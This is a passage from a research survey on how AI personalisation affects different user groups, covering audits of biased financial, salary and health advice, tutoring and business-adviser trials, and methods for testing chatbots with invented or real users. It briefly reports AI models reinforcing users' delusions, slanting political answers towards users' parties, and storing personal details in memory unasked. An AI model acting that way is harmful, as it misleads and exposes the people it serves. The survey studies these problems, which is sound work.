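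GPT-4o's own projections showed worse outcomes for women and disadvantaged castes, but the profiles describe hypothetical people and leave out facts needed to judge whether the advice was worse. A woman with almost no savings may be well advised to build an emergency fund before buying shares. If she has as much saved as the man, following the same advice could make her miss years of higher returns. Users who wanted financial advice hadn't asked the model to infer their wealth from their sex or caste.

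Some of the tailoring by caste may have been useful. Answers mentioned government schemes 34% of the time for General users, 36% when no caste was stated, and more than 70% for Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe users. Someone who qualifies for a scheme reserved for their caste would want to hear about it. But the keywords used to count these mentions also cover schemes open to all castes, such as Jan Dhan bank accounts, so a higher count could reflect help with eligibility or an assumption that the user is poor.

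### When the same answer is unsafe for some

Giving everyone the same advice can also do harm, because advice that suits some people may endanger others. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a "user-specific unsafe response" as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group. For example, a fasting plan for weight loss could be reasonable for most adults but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

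In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions based on Reddit posts, with any details about the person asking removed. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking into account debt, illness, isolation and access to help.

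Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of the same answers on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a particular one. The generic rating was about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users, it fell to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") on both health and finance, for all three models that wrote the answers. For users with medium vulnerability, it fell by about a point on health and hardly changed on finance. For the least vulnerable users, it stayed the same or rose.

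This kind of harm is already present in the non-personalised baseline, so it does not appear as a group loss from personalisation. Vulnerable users start out worse served than others, and an assistant that ignores their circumstances does not correct this. An evaluator who rates the baseline answers for an imaginary average user will miss the harm and may overestimate how well uniform advice works.

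Giving a model details about the user doesn't guarantee safe advice, either. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that people said they were most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the generic and the specific ratings. A model produced the ratings, and the researchers did not validate them against a large set of human judgements, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

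### Telling relevant attributes from irrelevant ones

An assistant therefore needs to use some attributes and ignore others. One way to tell them apart is to ask what an attribute adds once the assistant knows the facts that bear directly on the request, such as the user's budget, goals and health. An attribute is irrelevant to a request if, for any two of its values a and b:

best answer given (facts, a) = best answer given (facts, b)

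If sex matters to salary advice only because it hints at what the user wants, it is a proxy and stops mattering once the user has said what they want. If the user hasn't said, the assistant should ask or cover both possibilities. The assistant should use an attribute that still changes the best answer once the other relevant facts are known, because it affects what is safe or what the user is entitled to. The user's stated goal is one of those facts, so the assistant should not use an attribute merely as a reason to override it.

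| Request | Attribute | What it might stand in for | Still relevant once that is known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight | Wealth | Willingness to pay | No, the user wants the lowest price |
| Target salary | Sex | Priorities at work | No |
| How to invest | Caste | Income and savings | No |
| Which government schemes to apply for | Caste | Nothing, it can decide eligibility | Yes, if a scheme is reserved |
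| Plan for fasting | Diabetes | Nothing, it changes the risk | Yes |

An evaluator can test this by adding the missing facts to the request and then swapping the attribute. In the Indian benchmark, the man and the woman would have the same income and savings. If GPT-4o still recommended shares to one and a deposit to the other, guesses about wealth could no longer explain the difference. In the salary experiment, both candidates would state the same priorities.

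The shopping experiment comes close to such a test, because some users set a price limit. With a limit, the gap between wealthy and low-income users almost disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that the models had used wealth as a proxy for budget, but a limit also leaves less room for prices to differ. Using relevant information can still raise privacy concerns. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that using an email about someone's pension to choose a flight violates the terms on which the person shared it, even if they like the flight.

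The test gives no clear answer when users differ on whether they want the advice to reflect the attribute. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues mention a black student in the United States who asks which colleges to apply to. The student's grades, budget and subject don't settle whether the list should include historically black colleges, which were founded to educate black students when many other institutions excluded them. Some students would value such a college for its history and community, and a student who has never considered one may not think to ask. Others would feel that the assistant had sorted them by race.

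The assistant could ask, but asking only black students already treats them differently. If it asks everyone, it also has to ask about women's colleges, religious colleges and many others, and most students will find most of the questions pointless. The survey doesn't resolve this, because black respondents worried almost equally about generic and stereotyped answers.

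## Who gains and who loses when people use AI help in real life?

Most of the experiments so far scored what models wrote. Others have measured the exam marks, profits or texts of the people who used the help. Nearly all of these gave an AI assistant to only some people, so they can show who gains or loses from AI help, but not who does from personalisation. Only one of the five experiments below, on tutoring in Taipei, varied personalisation and kept the rest of the help the same.

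### The same tutor with and without personalisation

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot tutor, which was meant to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. As a non-personalised baseline, half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of practice problems, ordered from easy to hard within each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem to suit the student.

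For each student, the algorithm keeps many guesses about three things: how well the student performs at the start of a module, how fast they learn, and how good they could become. The first guesses come from a survey and the student's work in earlier modules. After every problem, the algorithm uses a method called particle filtering to update the probability of each guess, based on a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts the student needed and how well they used the chatbot. Asking what a line of code means counts as better use than asking for the solution. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of problems, chooses the one that should help the student progress most, and sets its first problem, at one of four levels of difficulty. It plans again after the student's next answer. Every student had to solve at least two "very hard", two "hard" and two "medium"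 problems in each module, so the algorithm could not give weaker students only easy work.

The final exam was on paper, with no devices allowed, so it measured what students had learned rather than what they could do with help. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, leaving out dropouts and some others, but the two halves did not differ significantly in how many students they lost. Students with the personalised sequence scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

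The table shows the gains by prior skill and by type of school. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the paper's p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large if personalisation made no difference.

| Students | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners in Python | 0.215 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Students with prior Python skill | 0.008 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
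| Less selective schools | 0.173 | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| More selective schools | 0.039 | −0.20 to 0.28 |

Beginners clearly gained, and students at less selective schools probably did too. This is good evidence against a general rule that personalisation harms people who start out behind, but weaker evidence that they gain more than others. Beginners gained about 0.21 standard deviations more than experienced students, but the interval for that difference runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.48, and the difference between the two types of school is even less certain. The results also don't rule out a loss for experienced students, whose interval extends to a fifth of a standard deviation below zero.

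Chung and colleagues attribute the beginners' gain to how well the problems suited them. A fixed sequence suits the typical student and cannot adjust for those who learn faster or slower. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with the personalised sequence spent longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others. A language model also rated their conversations with the chatbot as more productive. The extra time could account statistically for the whole gain, but the researchers did not assign practice time at random and do not claim it caused the gain.

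The algorithm also set harder problems on average, so harder problems might have helped everyone even without personalisation. A pilot study of just 28 students, which assigned difficulty at random, suggests otherwise, because harder problems seemed to help only students who could already code.

Two features of the trial limit how far its results apply to assistants such as ChatGPT. The algorithm personalised the order of the exercises but not the chatbot's answers, so the trial did not test profiles or memory. The students had also volunteered for a course that could strengthen their university applications, and many had highly educated parents. The Hechinger Report points out that it is unclear whether less motivated students who are behind at school would benefit as much.

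### Suggestions that suit one country better

Help that is the same for everyone may suit some people better than others. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen writers in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept one by pressing a key. The tool used the same instructions for everyone, so the experiment varied access to AI help, not personalisation.

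The suggestions made both Indian and American writers more productive, but the Americans gained more. Agarwal and colleagues describe this difference as a quality-of-service harm, because Indian users have to put in more effort to get a similar benefit.

The suggestions also made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', both in content, such as the foods they chose, and in style. They described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. A cartoon in the paper shows a user who was going to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone" instead.

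Measuring productivity alone would have shown a gain for both countries and missed this cultural loss. How much the loss matters depends on what the writer wants. Someone writing to an American employer may be glad to sound American, while someone describing a family festival may not. Text boxes that complete sentences also usually give writers no way to ask for a different style.

The samples were small, with 24 Indians writing without suggestions and 36 with them. The participants came from an English-language recruitment platform, and people less used to writing in English might gain more or less than they did.

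Personalisation could in principle help here. A tool that learned from a writer's earlier texts might preserve their style, but one that knew only that the writer was Indian might replace a Western default with an Indian stereotype. The experiment did not test either kind of tool.

### Similar advice, different choices

Even when two groups get similar advice, one may benefit and the other lose. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food outlets, poultry farms and internet shops. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

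Randomly chosen owners could consult an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions and offered to explain any of them further. The other owners received a guide to running a small business. Almost nobody seems to have used it, since only one person in the sample mentioned it when describing changes to their business. The experiment therefore compares AI advice with very little help. The adviser responded to what owners told it about their businesses, but the experiment included no less personalised version for comparison.

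Otis and colleagues surveyed the 640 owners four times over the two months after the adviser became available, and 97% completed all four surveys. The average effect on an index of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so the adviser may have done slight harm, had no effect, or helped modestly.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a plan to examine whether the effect depended on how well a business was already doing. They split the owners at the median. The published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser made low performers do nearly 10% worse and may have made high performers do over 15% better. Each figure compares owners in the same half who did and didn't have the adviser, so the low performers as a group lost ground rather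 than just gaining less. That loss came from AI advice, though, not from personalisation.

These percentages are uncertain because each comes from only about 320 owners. The published version reports the loss as a finding but says only that high performers "may have" benefited. The figures also changed between versions. The 2024 paper put the low performers' loss at about 8% and the difference between the two halves at 0.27 standard deviations, compared with "over 0.20" in the published version. The direction stayed the same, and the advance plan makes it less likely that the researchers found the pattern by searching through many groups. Several earlier studies of tasks such as writing and customer support had found a different pattern, in which AI help benefited the least productive workers most.

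To find out why the results differed, Otis and colleagues analysed the owners' questions, the adviser's answers, and what the owners said they had changed. Low and high performers asked similar numbers and kinds of questions, received similar types of suggestions, and were about equally likely to change something as a result. But the average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the two groups chose different ones to act on.

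Low performers were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and spend on advertising. If such advice doesn't suit the business, it reduces revenue and raises costs. High performers more often made specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

An invented example shows how choices alone can produce this result. Suppose the adviser gives every owner the same 20 suggestions. Ten of them would each raise profit by 3%, and the other ten would each lower it by 3%. Every owner follows five:

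- Strong owners choose four good suggestions and one bad one, so their profit rises by about 9%.
- Weak owners choose one good suggestion and four bad ones, so their profit falls by about 9%.

When the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero. Both groups received identical answers, so comparing the answers would reveal nothing. Counting how often each group followed the advice would also reveal nothing.

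*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an April 2026 magazine article by the researchers, attributes the losses to weaker performers lacking the judgement to know which advice to ignore. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment did not measure judgement, and the analysis of the owners' choices was exploratory. Struggling owners may have recognised the better ideas but lacked the money to carry them out. A price cut may also do more damage to a business with thin margins, in which case the same advice would suit one group worse than the other.

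The adviser used a model from 2023, and a current model might give fewer generic suggestions. Owners would still have to choose among suggestions from an adviser with limited knowledge of their business, so some of the problem would remain.

### Tutors that students rarely ask

People also differ in how much they use the help available to them. Two 2026 trials in middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, recorded students' use of an AI tutor and their test results. Neither trial varied personalisation on its own.

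*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning platform Khan Academy, over two school years in 18 schools. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. In those grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy during their daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo available beside each exercise. In the other grades, students had their usual remedial lessons, often with practice software that had no conversational AI. The trial therefore tested a package that included the tutor, exercises at each student's level and a standard routine.

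The package raised maths scores by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, although the 95% interval just includes zero. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice, so the tutor may have added little.

One likely reason is that students rarely used Khanmigo. Although 96% of students sent it at least one message in the second year, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk" ("I don't know").

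Use also varied widely between students. At the 10th percentile, a student contacted the tutor on 9% of practice days, compared with 71% at the 90th percentile. Oreopoulos and Low do not break these figures down by prior attainment or background, so it is unclear whether the weakest students asked for the least help. They cite earlier research in which better-off families were more likely to take up optional educational resources. Compulsory sessions got the Tennessee students to practise, but using the tutor was still optional. Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically in January 2026, with no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor.

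The trial found no clear differences in the effect by sex, ethnicity, family income, special educational needs, grade or earlier maths score. But for most of these comparisons, it could rule out only differences larger than about 0.05 standard deviations. The average gain per term was 0.04, so a group could have gained nothing without the trial detecting it. The trial also provides little evidence about strong students, because everyone in it was behind in maths when they joined.

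Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, built their own practice platform, NUMI, to isolate the effect of an AI tutor. Nearly 7,000 students in the same district, at all levels of attainment, used it for one lesson. Everyone had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and about half, chosen at random, also had the tutor. Separately, the researchers required a random half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

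After a student's first mistake, NUMI's tutor began to guide them through the solution one step at a time, without waiting for them to ask for help. Students with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule received an average of 2.3 such explanations in the lesson, and 42% of them typed at least one substantial message about the maths. This suggests that students engage more when help arrives at the moment they need it, although a single lesson with a new tool may attract more interest than two years with a familiar one.

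Under the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor raised the chance of a correct answer immediately after a mistake from 32% to 40%. It also slowed students down, with 58% reaching a fifth question in the first exercise, compared with 68% of those without the tutor. In a test a week later, 40.2% of students with the tutor correctly answered the question on that exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Among students who were free to move on at any time, the tutor had no detectable effect on test results.

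The table shows the tutor's effect on that question for several groups of students, all under the three-in-a-row rule. The margin is the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

| Students | Correct without the tutor | Gain with the tutor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median in maths | 46.5% | +3.0 points | ±5.9 |
| At or below the median in maths | 26.3% | +0.5 | ±5.1 |
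| Economically disadvantaged | 33.0% | +0.8 | ±6.3 |
| Not economically disadvantaged | 39.2% | +4.4 | ±4.3 |
| Free school lunch | 31.3% | +4.1 | ±4.9 |
| No free school lunch | 42.8% | +2.4 | ±4.9 |
| Hispanic | 32.7% | +7.1 | ±7.1 |
| Not Hispanic | 38.9% | +1.9 | ±4.1 |
| English learners | 29.4% | +6.3 | ±8.8 |
| Not English learners | 38.9% | +2.5 | ±3.9 |

Students who were already good at maths appear to have gained more than weaker students, as in Kenya. Hispanic students and English learners also appear to have gained more than others. None of these differences is large enough to distinguish from chance, and comparing so many groups makes a few large gaps likely even if the tutor helped everyone equally. Economically disadvantaged students seem to have gained less than others, but students with free school lunches seem to have gained more, although both are indicators of poverty.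 No group has a negative estimate, but the data are also compatible with a loss of four or five points for the weaker half in maths.

### Fit, choice and use as causes of unequal results

How well the help fits people, which advice they follow and how much they use the help can all make results unequal, but in different ways. Low use on its own usually leads to a smaller gain rather than a loss. If each conversation with a tutor helps everyone equally, a group that has a third as many conversations as another gains a third as much. It ends up worse off than before only if the tutor replaced something better. This was possible in the Khanmigo trial, where the package replaced the usual remedial lessons, although average scores rose.

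More use isn't always better, either. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better in maths practice but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students who rely most on such a tool could lose the most.

People who make the poor choice to follow bad advice may end up worse off than if they had received none. Poor fit can either reduce a gain or cause a loss. The Indian writers gained less productivity because of it, and it may also have contributed to the Kenyan losses if generic advice did more damage to weak businesses.

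Personalisation most directly affects how well the help fits each student, but in Taipei it also seems to have affected how students used it. Students given problems that suited them practised for longer and had better conversations with the chatbot, which was the same for everyone. A similar change might have helped the Tennessee students who ignored Khanmigo, though their exercises already matched their level and most of them still didn't ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether a tutor that remembered each student would do better.

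The effect of personalisation is harder to predict for people who have trouble choosing between good and bad advice. An adviser that knew more about each Kenyan business might have left out unsuitable price cuts, giving owners fewer bad options. Or it might have presented the same price cuts as tailored to the business, which could have made them harder to reject.

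## Do tests with invented users show what real users get?

Most of the evidence about personalisation and groups comes from invented users. In the usual audit, a researcher writes a request with a cue to the user's identity, such as a name or a stated sex, and then changes only that cue, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the cue. If the researcher also sends the request without a cue, the audit can show a group loss for that model and those requests. Such audits are cheap and can cover combinations of attributes that would be hard to find among volunteers.

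Applying the result to real users also assumes that the cue represents the group, that the profile resembles what an assistant knows about people, that whoever scores the answers judges them as the user would, and that the tested model behaves like the product. Recent studies cast doubt on each of these assumptions.

### One group, several cues

Two studies from January 2026 signalled the same demographic groups to language models in different ways. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The invented users asked whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on race or sex, and the models could reply only with yes, no or a number.

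The cue was a first name, a label such as "User is a Black male", or an earlier conversation by a real person from the group. For race, the researchers also had a model rewrite the requests in African American Vernacular English, a dialect many black Americans speak.

For each prompt, they measured how far each cue moved the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated these shifts. Three different lists of black names produced almost identical shifts (a correlation of about 0.99). Shifts from names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, those from earlier conversations and the other cues at about 0.7, and those from dialect and the other cues at only 0.49. The type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. Shifts for black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while shifts for the same group correlated at 0.66 across different types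 of cue.

One reason is that models often don't recognise the user's group. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models identified black users as black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

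A cue can also change a model's answer without the model inferring the user's race. OLMo never identified a user as black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. Deleting race from a stored profile would not help users whom a model treats differently because of their wording.

The choice of cue often determined which group appeared disadvantaged. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced reliably opposite results for whether black or white users got the higher salary or more "yes" answers. The same was true of men and women, also in eight of the nine. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. But the majority may be wrong, because the cues that disagreed with it most often, dialect and earlier conversations, are closer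 to what real users reveal than an explicit label is.

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues in seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini. The cues were names and explicit statements, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message, and earlier conversations, written by either people or a language model. The tasks included giving health, legal and salary advice, checking medical claims, writing about political issues, and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute.

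Across more than ten million responses, the correlations between cues ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations are higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found, largely because they compare the answers themselves rather than the shifts from a baseline. A model recommends a higher salary to a software engineer than to a cashier whatever the cue, so the answers would correlate almost perfectly even if a name added $2,000 for men and an explicit statement of gender added $2,000 for women.

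Despite the high correlations, different cues led to different conclusions about groups. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons, each of one task across ages, genders or ethnic groups. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, real conversations in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. In seven of those nine, no other cue produced exactly the same differences as the real conversations. When models judged personal disputes, they tended to be more accurate for black users than for white users if the cue was an earlier conversation, and less accurate if users stated their race.

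Adding a cue lowered accuracy on the disputes by up to seven percentage points compared with the study's no-cue baseline, so the loss from personalisation was more consistent than the ranking of the groups.

Many of the accuracy experiments described earlier stated the user's attributes outright, so they may overestimate the differences for people who never mention their background. An audit that uses only names can miss differences that appear when people write in their own way.

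### Real conversations instead of invented ones

Every statement in an invented profile is true of its user, but an assistant with memory has to infer such statements from conversations. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) examined 550 conversations by 50 real users from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They collected almost 19,000 human judgements on three stages of personalisation: extracting facts about the user, choosing which of them matter to a new request, and writing the answer.

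At the extraction stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts and preferences for each user. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the statements from real conversations, compared with synthetic ones. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalised too far, for instance by inferring that someone was learning French from one translation request. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. It credited one person with five years of marketing experience because of a fictional cover letter.

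Such errors could affect some groups more than others. Carers and interpreters, who often ask on someone else's behalf, might have more false facts recorded about them than most people. Zhang and colleagues did not compare groups, so there is no evidence yet on whether this happens.

Models also used too many of the facts they were given about a user. Each annotator judged about 20% of the facts to be relevant to a given request, while the five models tested selected 40–60%. One small model selected the fact that a user was creative for use in answering a simple factual question.

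For the writing stage, the researchers gave the models only facts that most annotators had judged relevant. Even so, annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers worse than or equal to a generic answer to the same request. On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above the neutral point, while Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it. An audit that starts from a correct, relevant profile skips the first two stages and may therefore miss many of the errors that real users face.

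The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, which limits what their ratings can show. An annotator might find a reference to a hobby pointless when the user would value it. The annotators also agreed only modestly with one another about which answers were better.

### When a model judges for the user

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many studies have a language model do the judging. In the same experiment, all five models rated personalised answers more highly than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, at about 0.37. Several models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned something about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators showed almost no preference either way. The models that made such remarks most often in their own answers tended to reward them most.

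A judge that understands a group poorly can hide a loss. Let w be the share of comparisons in which members of the group prefer the personalised answer, and a the share in which the judge picks the answer they prefer. If the judge is equally likely to err whichever answer they prefer, it will pick the personalised answer in this share of comparisons:

measured share = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose the group prefers the personalised answer only 30% of the time, so personalisation usually makes its answers worse. The result then depends on the judge's accuracy for that group:

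- With 90% accuracy, the measured share is 34%, and the loss is clear.
- With 60% accuracy, it is 46%, and personalisation seems to make little difference.
- With 31% accuracy, it is 58%, and the loss looks like a gain.

An accuracy of 31% is realistic for users with rare tastes. In one of the preference-learning experiments described earlier, a reward model trained on everyone's choices was that accurate for the minority.

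Using several models as judges may not solve the problem, because they can share the same mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues asked five models and human annotators which facts were relevant, the models agreed with one another more than the annotators did (an average of 0.60 against 0.43, where zero is chance and one is perfect agreement). Agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30, so a panel of models could look reliable while misjudging what people want.

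### The model and the product

Researchers usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), which connects software directly to a model. Most people use a product such as the ChatGPT website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. They sent each question to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other, with memory off in every account. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were more consistent.

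Testing models in ChatGPT rather than through the API can change which one looks fairer. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%).

The researchers tried to imitate the products through the API by adding versions of their hidden instructions that had circulated publicly, but the average size of the accuracy difference fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Part of the remaining gap may come from a difference between models, because the companies don't reveal exactly which model version each product uses.

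Auditors can't apply a standard correction either. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held long conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed less through the API, by a smaller margin. When they repeated a test through the same API connection two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed.

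Companies cite the difference between tests and real use when they reject an audit. In October 2026, researchers used the API to have a GPT model choose candidates in the US midterm elections, and it picked Democrats 97% of the time. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

Real and invented users also differ in what the model remembers about them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people ask questions through their own accounts, then tried to reproduce the results with invented users by giving the model randomly chosen past conversations, past conversations related to the question, or a written profile. Recommendations to real users varied more than those to invented users with past conversations. Written profiles tended to produce even more variation than real accounts, so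 they may exaggerate how much personalisation changes the answers.

Another option is to test invented users in the real product. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how ChatGPT responds to a user's apparent political views, including through its memory and custom instructions. Such tests include the product's hidden instructions and tools, but the user's history is still made up.

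### The Princeton audit

An audit by CITP at Princeton is the closest test of what memory does in real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants gave the researchers their party, ideology, voting intentions and demographics. The researchers did not pass this to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations.

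A browser extension then sent political questions through each participant's own account, covering the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was which candidate to support for the Texas Senate seat, given that the user's main concern was the cost of living.

The extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). Each model received all four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

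Asking twice with each setting makes it possible to subtract random variation:

effect of memory = average difference between "on" and "off" answers − average difference between answers with the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory both score −2, and the two without it score 0 and −1. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives differences of 2, 1, 2 and 1 points, an average of 1.5. The two answers with memory don't differ from each other, and the two without it differ by 1 point, an average of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 gives a memory effect of 1 point. Someone who asked only once with each setting might have reported a difference of 2 points.

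In the audit, the difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The change was largest for questions about news. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, so Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones.

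Individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation, both with memory on. The slant seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasised. CITP found that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

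CITP calls the analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. The audit shows that memory makes answers differ between users, but it does not show that a minority is worse off. It measured political slant, not accuracy or usefulness, and the shift affected supporters of both parties. Some people may prefer answers closer to their own views, while others would consider them a disservice. The participants were also people willing to install research software, and models rated the slant.

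The design could still reveal a group loss if researchers scored the quality of the answers and reported it for each group. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences between people who choose to use memory and people who don't can't produce a false gain. The sample size would be a problem, because 160 participants would include few people from any small group.

### Which questions need real accounts?

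Tests with invented users are better for finding causes. Real people differ in many ways at once, so auditors can rarely tell from their accounts whether a name, a dialect or an old conversation changed the answer. But only real accounts can show how much the answers change in practice and for how many people.

| Question | Invented users | Real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Can this cue change the answer? | Yes | Only if researchers can vary the cue |
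| Which part of a profile causes the change? | Yes, for the parts tested | Rarely |
| How much does memory change the answers people get? | No | Yes, by switching it on and off |
| Does the product leave a group worse off? | No, but they can suggest where to look | Yes, if the test scores quality for each group |

Researchers have limited access to real accounts. Wang, Baumann and colleagues point out that the companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of their websites, even for research. To avoid overloading the products, they also limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours, and they cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858. Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked volunteers only 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys.

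Privacy is a harder problem, because the information that makes real accounts worth testing is often sensitive. A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries found that ChatGPT had created most of the entries without being asked and that they often contained psychological or other personal details, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). CITP let participants read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing, and used software to remove sensitive information. These protections could also remove evidence of harm, since people may be most likely to hide answers that mention an illness or a debt.

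Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to explain how their personalisation works and to give researchers anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones with the same mix of characteristics as real users. These profiles would make invented users more realistic without exposing anyone's account. They might help least with small groups, because rare combinations of attributes identify people most easily, so a company may have to leave those combinations out.

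## How much data does it take to show that a group is harmed?

CITP's audit had 160 participants. In an audit that size, a group that makes up 5% of users would have about eight members, so only a very large loss would stand out from chance. A useful audit often needs hundreds or thousands of people from each group, and the number rises steeply as the loss gets smaller.

### Testing for harm and testing for gain

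A statistical test starts from an assumption and rejects it only if the data would be improbable under it. If Δ is the group gain, an evaluator can start from any of three assumptions:

| Test for | Starting assumption | Conclusion if the data contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Δ ≥ 0 | The group lost |
| Gain | Δ ≤ 0 | The group gained |
| Absence of a large loss | Δ ≤ −t | The group lost less than t, if anything |

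When a group is small, the data often contradict none of these assumptions. Whether the developer uses personalisation then depends on whether they require evidence of harm to turn it off or evidence of gain to turn it on. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that if a sensitive attribute such as HIV status has no detectable effect, the developer may do better not to ask for it.

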